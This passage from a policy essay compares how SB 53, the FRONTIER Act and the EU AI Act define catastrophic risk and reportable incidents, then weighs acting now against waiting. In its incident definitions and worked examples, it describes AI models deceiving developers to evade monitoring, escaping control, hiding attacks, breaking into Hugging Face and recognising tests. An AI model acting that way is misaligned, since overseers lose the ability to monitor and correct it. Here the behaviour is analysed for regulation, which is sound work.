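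The FRONTIER Act's definitions are less settled. The July bill added a "single incident" limit and coverage of deception to its sponsors' June draft. The July text is the latest listed on LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan's office summarised a revised version but did not release its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting.

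Small differences in wording can decide whether a law covers a disaster. SB 53's list of weapons leaves out cyber weapons, and the law mentions cyberattacks only in the item about a model acting without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network, that item does not cover the attack, even if many patients die. The July FRONTIER text closes this gap by adding cyber weapons to that list.

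The two texts also set different standards for a model's help. The help must be "expert-level" in California and "not publicly available" under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a model reads 400 published papers and turns them into a workable plan for growing a pathogen. That is expert-level help, but every fact in the plan is public, so a developer could argue that it does not meet the federal test. The developer could argue the same in California, because both texts exclude information that is already available in a "substantially similar form" from another kind of source. A court would have to decide whether a finished plan is substantially similar to 400 scattered papers.

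The casualty count is crude because it treats a death and a serious injury equally. An incident with 51 serious injuries meets the threshold, but one with 50 deaths does not. Casualties and damage also cannot be combined to meet the threshold.

Damage is also hard to count. A factory that loses power may lose a week of sales even if its machines are fine, and lost sales are not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property". SB 1047 referred to "damage" without limiting it to property, which would probably have made lost sales easier to count. SB 53 covers tangible and intangible property. Shares are intangible property, so a lawyer in California could try to include a fall in a company's share price. The FRONTIER Act rules this out by excluding "the loss of value of equity".

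### Which developers the definitions reach

These definitions matter only for models above the computation threshold. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that threshold, as well as the original training run. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold, so it can have duties before the model exists.

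Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to larger companies. In California and New York a "large" developer is one with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act has two higher tiers, measured over the previous 36 months:

- A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

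A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would be neither large nor very large, and it would also be outside the "large" category in both states. It would still have the basic duties of a frontier developer, such as reporting incidents, but it could keep its safety plan private. A revenue test is a sensible way to spare start-ups, but it can miss a developer that builds powerful systems only for its own use.

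The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise these thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, even though better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. To keep covering models of the same capability, the thresholds would have to fall, which would require Congress to pass a new law.

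### The FRONTIER Act's nested terms

In the bill text on Lori Trahan's website, four terms build on one another, starting with "catastrophic risk", so any ambiguity in that term carries over to the other three.

The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model only after finding such a risk, at least provisionally, so the meaning of "present" affects how early the secretary could act. A house with bad wiring has a fire risk today, even if the fire is ten years away. If "present" means only that the risk already exists, almost every catastrophic risk would be imminent. A court would probably read the term more narrowly, because otherwise "imminent" would add nothing. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, also seems to read it narrowly, since it wants the government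 to have tools for acting before a catastrophe is imminent.

A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or changes or copies them without permission;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

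*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act require no harm, though the government can still act only on large events. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a frontier model and did nothing with it, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

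"Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is the hardest of the four terms to apply. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body, to assess whether they meet this standard.

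The bill does not prescribe a formula. The obvious method is to multiply the size of a possible catastrophe, *H*, by its probability, *p*, and compare the result with the expected benefits, *B*. The benefits outweigh the risk when *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/*H*.

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, a little less than US agencies often use, the loss would be $1 trillion. The precautions are acceptable if the chance of the catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier who estimates 1% would pass the model and one who estimates 5% would fail it, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

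The answer changes even more if the catastrophe is human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so with $20 billion of benefits the highest acceptable chance is about 1 in 4 million. But Stuart Russell told senators that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion. If a verifier credited that whole sum to one model, a 17% chance of extinction would be acceptable by the same calculation. Most people would probably side with Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, who ruled out even a 1% chance. They would be rejecting the idea that enough benefit can justify any risk, a question of values that testing a model can't settle.

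Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but clinical trials give them measured rates of both. Regulators of frontier AI have no comparable data on catastrophes. Even if developers released 100 similar models without a disaster, that record would be statistically compatible with about a 3% chance of disaster per release. Tests can show whether a model will explain how to attack a water plant, but not how many people will try or how many will succeed.

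Only catastrophic risk counts against the benefits. A model certain to cause dozens of separate attacks, each injuring 40 people, might pass because no single attack would reach the threshold. The benefits have no minimum, so a verifier could count every hour the model saved an office worker.

The bill requires the verifier to give its "professional judgment" on whether a developer's response to an assessment is adequate. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, defended this approach in *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' comments from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. He argued that writing perfect, fixed rules would not work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He preferred a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

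Freedman is right that a fixed test would soon be out of date, but Fathom has promoted independent verification for some time and so has a stake in the argument. Real-world results are also a weak test of how well a verifier judges rare events. A verifier that wrongly accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster would look competent in 99 years out of 100. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved failed to reach acceptable levels, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But officials would have to use the same standard to decide whether the models had failed. Congress could make disagreements easier to see by requiring verifiers to publish their estimates of *p*, *H* and *B*.

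### An attack on a power grid

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions work together. A man with modest computer skills uses a frontier model to plan an attack on a regional power grid and write the malicious code. He could not have found equivalent help elsewhere. He directs the model throughout, and the developer knows nothing about the plan. The attack cuts power for four days in freezing weather. It kills 12 people, seriously injures 30, and does $700 million in damage, all of it to property.

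The 42 deaths and serious injuries are nine fewer than the 51 needed in California, in New York and under the FRONTIER Act, and the $700 million in damage is also too small. The attack would have met SB 1047's threshold if the model gave "precise instructions" for it, because the damage exceeded $500 million and the target was critical infrastructure. It would have fallen below both the casualty and damage thresholds in RAISE as first passed.

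If the same attack had killed 500 people, it would have met the severity threshold in every US text in the comparison. SB 53 still would not have covered it, because the man was directing the model and California's list does not include help with a cyber weapon. New York has the same definition. The FRONTIER Act would have covered it as help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available.

The result could also depend on how the damage is valued. If $500 million of the $700 million were lost sales, the property damage might be only $200 million. If the power company's shares also lost $400 million in value, a lawyer in California could add that to the $700 million and argue for a total of $1.1 billion. That argument would fail under the FRONTIER Act, which excludes falls in share value.

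The developer's duty to report the original attack, which caused 42 casualties, depends more on how the attack happened than on how many people it hurt.

| Version of the attack | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, if the grid were in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man directs the model throughout | No report | Probably no report | Report |
| He runs the model on stolen weights | Report, because people were hurt | Report, required from the time the developer learns of the theft | Report |
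| The model escapes its developer's and user's control and attacks the grid | Report, because people were hurt | Report, even if nobody had been hurt | Report |
| The model hides the attack from its developer's monitoring | Report, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report, on the same condition | Report |

New York's and Illinois's incident rules resemble California's, so they would probably lead to similar results. SB 1047 would also have required a report of the first version, because someone had used the model without authorisation to cause a critical harm.

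The FRONTIER Act's entry in the first row is "probably" because the bill does not specify whether the harm itself has to pass the threshold. The bill counts "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as an incident. The developer would argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, since only 42 people were hurt. A prosecutor could answer that the attack might foreseeably have hurt thousands, and that it was luck that the hospitals had generators. The developer's reading seems more natural, but a drafter could remove the doubt with one sentence.

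Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make the attack on the grid a "serious incident". The victims died of cold, which counts because the Act covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. The power outage itself may not qualify, because the Act requires disruption of critical infrastructure to be "serious and irreversible" and engineers restored the grid in four days. A model that can help with such an attack would probably also pose a systemic risk, since the Act's preamble mentions disruption of critical sectors.

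Although no report would be required in the United States, the attack is good evidence that the model could help someone cause a larger disaster. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to consider this evidence when assessing the model, and a very large developer's verifier might withdraw its approval. But officials in California would probably learn about the model's role from the police or the press. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complains more broadly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement of SB 53 has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

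### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call the thresholds arbitrary, since neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act explains why 51 casualties count as a catastrophe but 50 do not, or why the sum is $1 billion when SB 1047 set it at $500 million. But any threshold has cases just below it, and vague wording such as SB 1047's "mass casualties" would have left a developer guessing whether 12 deaths were enough.

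The exact number also matters less in planning than in reporting. A company that assesses a model before release cannot predict whether an attack on a grid would hurt 45 people or 55. It can tell an attack that might hurt a few people from one that might hurt thousands, so the threshold is precise enough for planning. After an attack, when there is a count, whether the company has to report it can depend on a difference of nine casualties.

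Keeping the same figure also makes laws consistent. New York adopted California's definition, which allowed companies to write one safety plan for both states. Anthropic's October draft bill also used California's damage threshold. But copying a definition also copies its mistakes, as when New York adopted California's list of weapons, which omits cyber weapons.

Inflation will gradually lower the real value of the dollar threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so smaller disasters will qualify. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the revenue and spending thresholds for inflation, but not the $1 billion damage threshold. The June draft would have required yearly recommendations on updating key definitions, and California has a similar requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

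The single-incident rule leaves out harms that build up slowly. Suppose AI agents steal $2,000 from each of a million people over a year, for a total of $2 billion. SB 53 does not specify whether this is one incident or a million. A court might count a single criminal campaign as one incident, but it could hardly do the same for a gradual loss of jobs or a slow shift of decisions from people to machines, because neither involves an identifiable event. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is broad enough to include effects on "society as a whole", but it sets no numerical threshold, so officials have to judge which effects are serious enough.

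Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it is meant to be narrow. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it for concentrating on the few companies at the frontier and leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone". The bill would also preserve state laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy that apply to the companies and people who use AI, as well as laws that protect children. This is a good answer for fraud and discrimination, since legislatures can write separate rules for them, but a weaker one for a gradual loss of human control, which few other laws deal with.

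The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident but does not define it, and experts use the term in both a strict and a loose sense. A developer might never report anything if it counted only cases where control is almost impossible to regain, but it might have to report every agent that ignored an instruction to stop if it counted every lapse in control.

The phrase "loss of control" is just as vague in SB 53, but it causes fewer problems there because the loss of control must also cause death or bodily injury, which a doctor can confirm. That requirement, however, excludes events like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents injured nobody. California would have required a report only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in would probably have counted as an incident under the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu's AI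 Kill Switch Act might not have covered it, because the break-in began in a test and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Freedman's argument for independent verifiers only partly answers this objection. A verifier can judge whether a developer's controls are good, but the developer has to decide within 72 hours whether an event was a loss of control. Smaller developers would not need a verifier. The July bill lets officials set minimum requirements for how companies identify and respond to incidents, which might allow them to clarify "loss of control", but it does not require them to do so.

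Congress could instead define loss of control by events that a developer can look up in its records, such as an agent entering a system it had no permission to use, continuing to run after a command to stop, or turning off its own monitoring. The list would miss some dangerous behaviour and include some harmless faults, so officials would need the power to change it. But two engineers who read the same log would usually agree whether one of these events had happened.

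## Deciding whether to act before harm occurs

Lawmakers who agree on what counts as a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to regulate before one happens. On 13 September 2026 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive action now", while the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, urged colleagues to resist an "emergency moratorium", as Phifer reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). Both wanted some protection against AI's dangers, but they disagreed about whether Congress was more likely to do damage by acting too soon or too late, and governments have made both mistakes with earlier technologies.

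### The case for acting first

Waiting for harm makes sense only if people can survive the harm and repair it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than from a model that stays on the company's computers. If testers discover a month later that the model helps people grow pathogens, a new law can stop the next release but can't do much about the copies people have already downloaded.

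AI also changes faster than legislatures work, since a bill can easily spend seven months in one committee. The scientists who led the first edition of the safety report, in January 2025, soon found a yearly schedule too slow, and explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an update between editions. In February 2026 the second edition judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By September, seven months later, the UN's scientific panel, using its looser definition, had found the conditions for loss of control in a real system.

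People are also bad at anticipating steady exponential growth. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar growth would level off or decline, while the industry grew roughly 25% a year. At that rate, an industry becomes about nine times as large in ten years.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and control is slow and expensive. A rule on how AI agents may spend money, for example, is easier to impose before millions of people use them for shopping.

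Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control by the time its effects are known. People often cite this as a reason to regulate early, but it is equally a reason to expect early rules to be bad. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct.

A legislature that waits for testing to settle whether to regulate could have to rely on worse tests than it has now. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a test before release can miss a dangerous ability.

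### The case for waiting

Early rules can target the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated digital audio recorders. People began copying music on personal computers instead, which made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The computation thresholds in current AI laws are starting to become outdated in a similar way.

Safeguards can also become outdated. The UN panel asked whether those designed today will still work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Fast change is therefore a reason both to act early and to wait, because it gives lawmakers less time and shortens the useful life of the rules they write.

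Winter and Bullock think the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than its law on home taping. The hands-off approach looks worse if social media is included, because Congress still had no privacy standards by the time the companies were rich and nearly everyone used their products, much as Collingridge predicted.

Regulation can also cause deaths by holding back useful technology. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive rules made nuclear power too expensive, and that the air pollution it could have replaced has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Nobody can name a person who died because a company didn't build a reactor, so these deaths put much less pressure on politicians than an accident would. The same would be true of patients who miss a treatment because a rule slowed the AI research behind it.

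Early rules may protect the companies that already lead the market. Michael Frank warned against "regulatory moats" around firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Google and Facebook both started years after the World Wide Web entered the public domain in 1993, and they might never have existed if Congress had written rules in 1994 that only the leading technology companies of the day could afford to follow.

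Frank also thought legislators could leave some hard questions to judges. If an algorithm hacks into a computer, he wrote, somebody is presumably liable under existing computer crime law, and courts can work out whether that is the developer or the user. The Hugging Face break-in is close to his example. Courts are good at deciding who pays for a particular injury, but they act after it happens and may take years.

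Yet Frank wanted Congress to begin with existential risk. He reasoned that it had support in both parties, that starting with the worst harms would help prevent overregulation, and that even a small chance of extinction deserved some money and attention. For comparison, NASA was spending about $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids. He argued for restraint mainly against broad laws such as the EU's AI Act, and that argument is compatible with an early law on a few extreme dangers.

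### Precaution and permission

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where environmental damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. It does not require governments to ban an activity just because its risks are uncertain.

Other versions of precaution go much further. Winter and Bullock describe an extreme one, under which the government would forbid any activity that might endanger public health or safety until those who want to do it prove it is safe. They argue that this would ban transformative AI for the foreseeable future. The European Union uses a milder version, in which officials weigh the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's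 AI Act refers to this milder version. A politician who invokes "precaution" could mean either one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it would forbid both regulating and not regulating, since each carries risks. For example, both nuclear reactors and the coal plants that ran in their place could kill people.

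Some scholars defend strict precaution only for catastrophes. If extinction is an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits may be infinite too, because AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise destroy civilisation. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a five-year delay would postpone most of AI's benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently. Delay is the greater danger only if AI is more likely to prevent another catastrophe in those five years than the delay is to prevent one caused by AI, and nobody has good figures for either probability. Winter and Bullock add that a pause in democracies might not reduce the danger much, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

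Defenders of "permissionless innovation" start from the opposite default. Adam Thierer, the libertarian writer who has done most to promote the phrase, thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He argues that societies learn by trial and error, and that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. Winter and Bullock summarise his position on AI as one in which the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

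Thierer's approach works well when errors are small enough to learn from. If an AI tutor teaches bad algebra, parents complain and the company fixes it or loses their business. The approach is much less reassuring when an error could kill a million people. Winter and Bullock note that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, however strongly they believed in markets. But they also think detailed rules on nuclear weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them, so lawmakers can't use the comparison to decide how close dangerous AI has to be before they write rules.

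Much of this dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Strict precaution requires the developer to prove that a model is safe, while permissionless innovation requires the government to prove that it is dangerous. Neither can prove much about frontier AI, so the side that bears the burden usually loses.

### How much evidence to demand

Bengio and colleagues say the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises because AI's abilities change faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects. The evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but for dangers that depend on future abilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their report doesn't recommend how to resolve the dilemma because its remit excludes policy recommendations.

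In September 2024, during the dispute over California's SB 1047, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk. They wanted research on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency from developers, laboratory tests for dangerous abilities, and reports of misuse after release. Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the bill that month.

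Others who used similar language opposed new rules more strongly. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood AI's marginal risks, and that discussion of those risks was still largely about hypotheticals.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that demanding too much proof before regulating can prevent people from ever getting that proof. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. After Microsoft's AI search assistant, Bing Chat, threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report that other researchers could have learned from. The paper also quotes legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help an opponent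 in court. A company that follows such advice will have fewer documents for a legislature to find.

A record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this history helped people disregard safety warnings. Nine successful flights are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight.

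Casper and colleagues draw their most pointed comparison with the tobacco industry. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company deny the urgency of the health risks and later broke with it. He called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues describe similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also found that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 proposal, including a Meta vice-president, had commercial ties that the proposal had not disclosed. The proposal later included a general note that some signatories had other affiliations, but the note did not list them.

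The comparison shows that an industry can misuse a call for evidence. It is much weaker as a prediction about AI because the dangers in all four cases were real. Estimating how often a demand for proof is a mistake would also require counting false alarms. By the mid-1960s, there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the evidence on loss of control was thin when Casper and colleagues wrote. The undisclosed interests are a good reason to read the 2024 proposal carefully, but its request for transparency would have put new demands on the same companies.

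*Pitfalls* distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of information can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute.

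They answer two objections. The first is cost, and they reply that large developers had already promised to do much of the work. The second is that information gathered now might lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which would be a proper use of evidence.

The line between the two kinds of rule is less clear than Casper and colleagues suggest. Registering a model takes some paperwork. An independent assessment before release is also a process rule, but one that takes three months could delay the product by that long. Their argument is strongest for the rules on their list that burden developers least.

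Bommasani and colleagues had also suggested a registry of capable models and reports of adverse events, so the two camps overlap more than their titles imply. The 2024 proposal mostly left open whether the law should require the registry or the reports. A legislature could require the less burdensome reports now and keep the high standard of proof for more burdensome restrictions. It could also accept, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* does, that evidence includes prediction and simulation as well as observed harm.

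### Johnson's case against emergency lawmaking

Johnson was answering calls to cancel the House's recess and pass AI safeguards. The House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times. Johnson told CNN that if Congress "races in" with an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He also said that AI companies did not agree on what the guardrails should be, that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI, and that the companies could stop work at any time.

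He also said on NBC the same day that the country needed some guardrails, and that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". In March he had asked for a single national framework while urging the government to resist "the siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*.

Johnson was right that haste was dangerous. Four days is too short to debate a moratorium on a major industry, and members would have voted on a text that few of them had read. That justifies taking the weeks or months that drafting needs, but it has little bearing on whether to wait longer. Congress could also have considered a much smaller measure, such as a temporary duty to report serious incidents.

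His other reasons are less persuasive. If Congress waits for the companies to agree, any one of them can block a law by disagreeing. Congress's lack of expertise is a reason for it to hire experts, and the problem will remain next year if it doesn't. The companies can stop whenever they like, but a company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But competitors that agree to slow down together might break antitrust law, and CBS News reported that one proposal in Congress would waive that law so that they could coordinate on safety.

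The strength of the argument about China depends on the proposed rule. American companies could lose much of their lead under a year's moratorium, while a reporting duty would take a few employees' time. Johnson gave no estimate for either. Some of his fellow Republicans disagreed with him about urgency. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, for example, wanted a special session on AI.

### A worked comparison of acting and waiting

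A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a legislature can pass a safety rule now, or wait and pass the same rule if there is a warning. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real (2%).
- *D* is the loss if the danger is real and nothing prevents it ($1,000 billion).
- *a* is the share of that loss the rule would prevent (50%).
- *C* is the cost of the rule ($5 billion).
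- *q* is the chance, if the danger is real, that a warning comes and a law follows in time.
- *f* is the chance, if the danger is not real, that a false alarm leads to the law anyway (10%).

A legislature that acts now pays *C* whatever happens. If the danger is real, the public also suffers the part of the loss that the rule fails to prevent. The expected cost of acting is therefore:

*C* + *p* · *D* · (1 − *a*)

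With these numbers it is 5 + 10, or $15 billion. A legislature that waits faces four possible outcomes:

| Outcome of waiting | Chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger, law in time | *p* · *q* | *C* + *D* · (1 − *a*) |
| Real danger, no law in time | *p* · (1 − *q*) | *D* |
| No danger, law after a false alarm | (1 − *p*) · *f* | *C* |
| No danger, no law | (1 − *p*) · (1 − *f*) | 0 |

Let *W* be the chance that a legislature that waits ends up paying for the rule anyway. It pays in the first and third rows, so *W* = *p* · *q* + (1 − *p*) · *f*. Multiplying each cost by its chance and adding the results gives the expected cost of waiting:

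*C* · *W* + *p* · *D* · (1 − *a* · *q*)

Acting now is better when its expected cost is lower than this. Rearranging that condition gives:

*p* · *a* · *D* · (1 − *q*) > *C* · (1 − *W*)

The left side is the expected extra loss that acting now would prevent, and the right side is the expected extra cost of acting now.

| | *q* = 80% | *q* = 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss prevented by acting now | $2.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
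| Extra cost of acting now | $4.43 billion | $4.48 billion |
| Total expected cost of acting | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Total expected cost of waiting | $12.6 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Better choice | Wait | Act |

The two choices cost the same when *q* is about 55%.

The same danger could have either value of *q*, depending on the legislature. Suppose a real danger gives a warning 80% of the time. Then *q* is 80% if the legislature always responds in time, and 32% if it responds in time to only 40% of warnings. Someone who wants to wait therefore has to believe that the legislature will act later, and its record after past warnings is direct evidence of whether it will. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was a fairly clear warning, but The Straits Times reported that two months later none of the House's AI proposals appeared close to becoming law.

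The probability of the danger matters a great deal too:

| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Any value |
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 92% |

Two lawmakers could agree about how Congress works and what the rule would cost, and still vote differently because they disagree about how likely the harm is. One who puts the chance of harm at 10% should wait only if almost certain that Congress would pass a law in time, while one who puts it at 0.5% should wait even if Congress would never act.

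### What the model leaves out

The model uses a fixed cost for the rule, but the lost benefits can grow over time. If a rule slows medical research, each year's missing discoveries also hold back the next year's work. At a 2% chance of danger, waiting is the better choice for any value of *q* once the rule costs more than about $11 billion. A critic who expects large lost benefits can therefore accept every other number in the model and still oppose the rule.

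It also leaves out learning. A law written after a warning may be better than one written in advance, because its drafters know more. If the later law would prevent 70% of the loss and the early one only 50%, the break-even value of *q* falls from 55% to about 39%. But lawmakers can also learn from an early rule, for instance if it requires companies to report incidents that nobody would otherwise hear about.

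Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, no one can estimate *p* with any confidence, but members of Congress still have to vote. With the other numbers unchanged and *q* at 32%, voting to wait makes sense only if the danger is less than about 1.3% likely, and members can at least consider whether that seems too low.

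Some losses, such as human extinction or a people's loss of control over its own government, have no agreed dollar value. If *D* is $80 quadrillion, the earlier figure for extinction, acting now would be the better choice under the formula even at a *q* of 80%, provided the danger were more likely than about 1 in 1.8 million. Almost any rule would pass that test, including many that contradict one another. A lawmaker may reasonably decide that some outcomes are intolerable, but has to base that judgement on something other than the formula.

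### Preparing before deciding

In the model, a higher *q* makes waiting safer. Raising *q* from 32% to 80% cuts the expected cost of waiting by about $4.8 billion. If the preparation cost less than $2.4 billion, preparing and then waiting would be cheaper than either passing the rule now or waiting unprepared.

Winter and Bullock propose something like this under the name "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Their proposed measures are reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, information sharing with allies, definitions that officials can update quickly, government testing of models, and security standards for model weights. Recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably finish too late.

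They would put almost no limit on spending. They argue that a programme with only a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history justifies its cost many times over. This resembles the argument for strict precaution that they reject, in which a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. A 5% chance of a trivial improvement wouldn't justify unlimited spending, and the same experts can't work on two programmes at once. The case for modest spending is much stronger and doesn't depend on the claim about unlimited sums.

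In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani (who led the 2024 proposal on evidence) and Narayanan (2026) also want governments to prepare, but they would prepare society more broadly. They accept that advanced AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast the effects arrive. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who treat superintelligence as all-powerful and people who want to preserve every existing institution as it is. They think slowing AI down can provide valuable time but becomes harmful if protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

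They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. They also warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

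Their point about slow adoption is convincing for jobs and medicine. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution having to adopt them first. Resilience is the part of their programme that deals with such cases. A hospital with good backups and a practised emergency plan loses less in an attack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. The money is well spent even if the worst fears about AI are wrong, since criminals were attacking hospitals' computers long before these models existed.

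One weakness of preparation is that a government can go on preparing indefinitely. Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive response may become necessary if serious dangers appear, but somebody has to decide when that point has come, probably under pressure from companies that want to delay it. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues suggested agreeing in advance on a blueprint that matches particular conditions, such as a new ability or a demonstrated harm, to particular responses. For example, if independent testers find a model able to take down a power grid unaided, its developer might have to keep it off the market until the safeguards pass a test. Two lawmakers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 10% might both accept that rule, even though they would disagree about how soon a model will have that ability.

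## Choosing the legal instruments

Most serious bills on frontier AI combine rules that apply before harm with rules that apply after it. The table lists eight instruments, from the most responsive to the most anticipatory.

| Instrument | What must already have happened | What the state needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Somebody suffered harm | Who caused it, and whether they took reasonable care | The loss is too large for anyone to repay |
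| Incident reporting | Something went wrong, perhaps harmlessly | What the developer saw | The developer misses the event or keeps quiet |
| Published safety plan | A company reached a certain size | What the company promised | The company promises very little |
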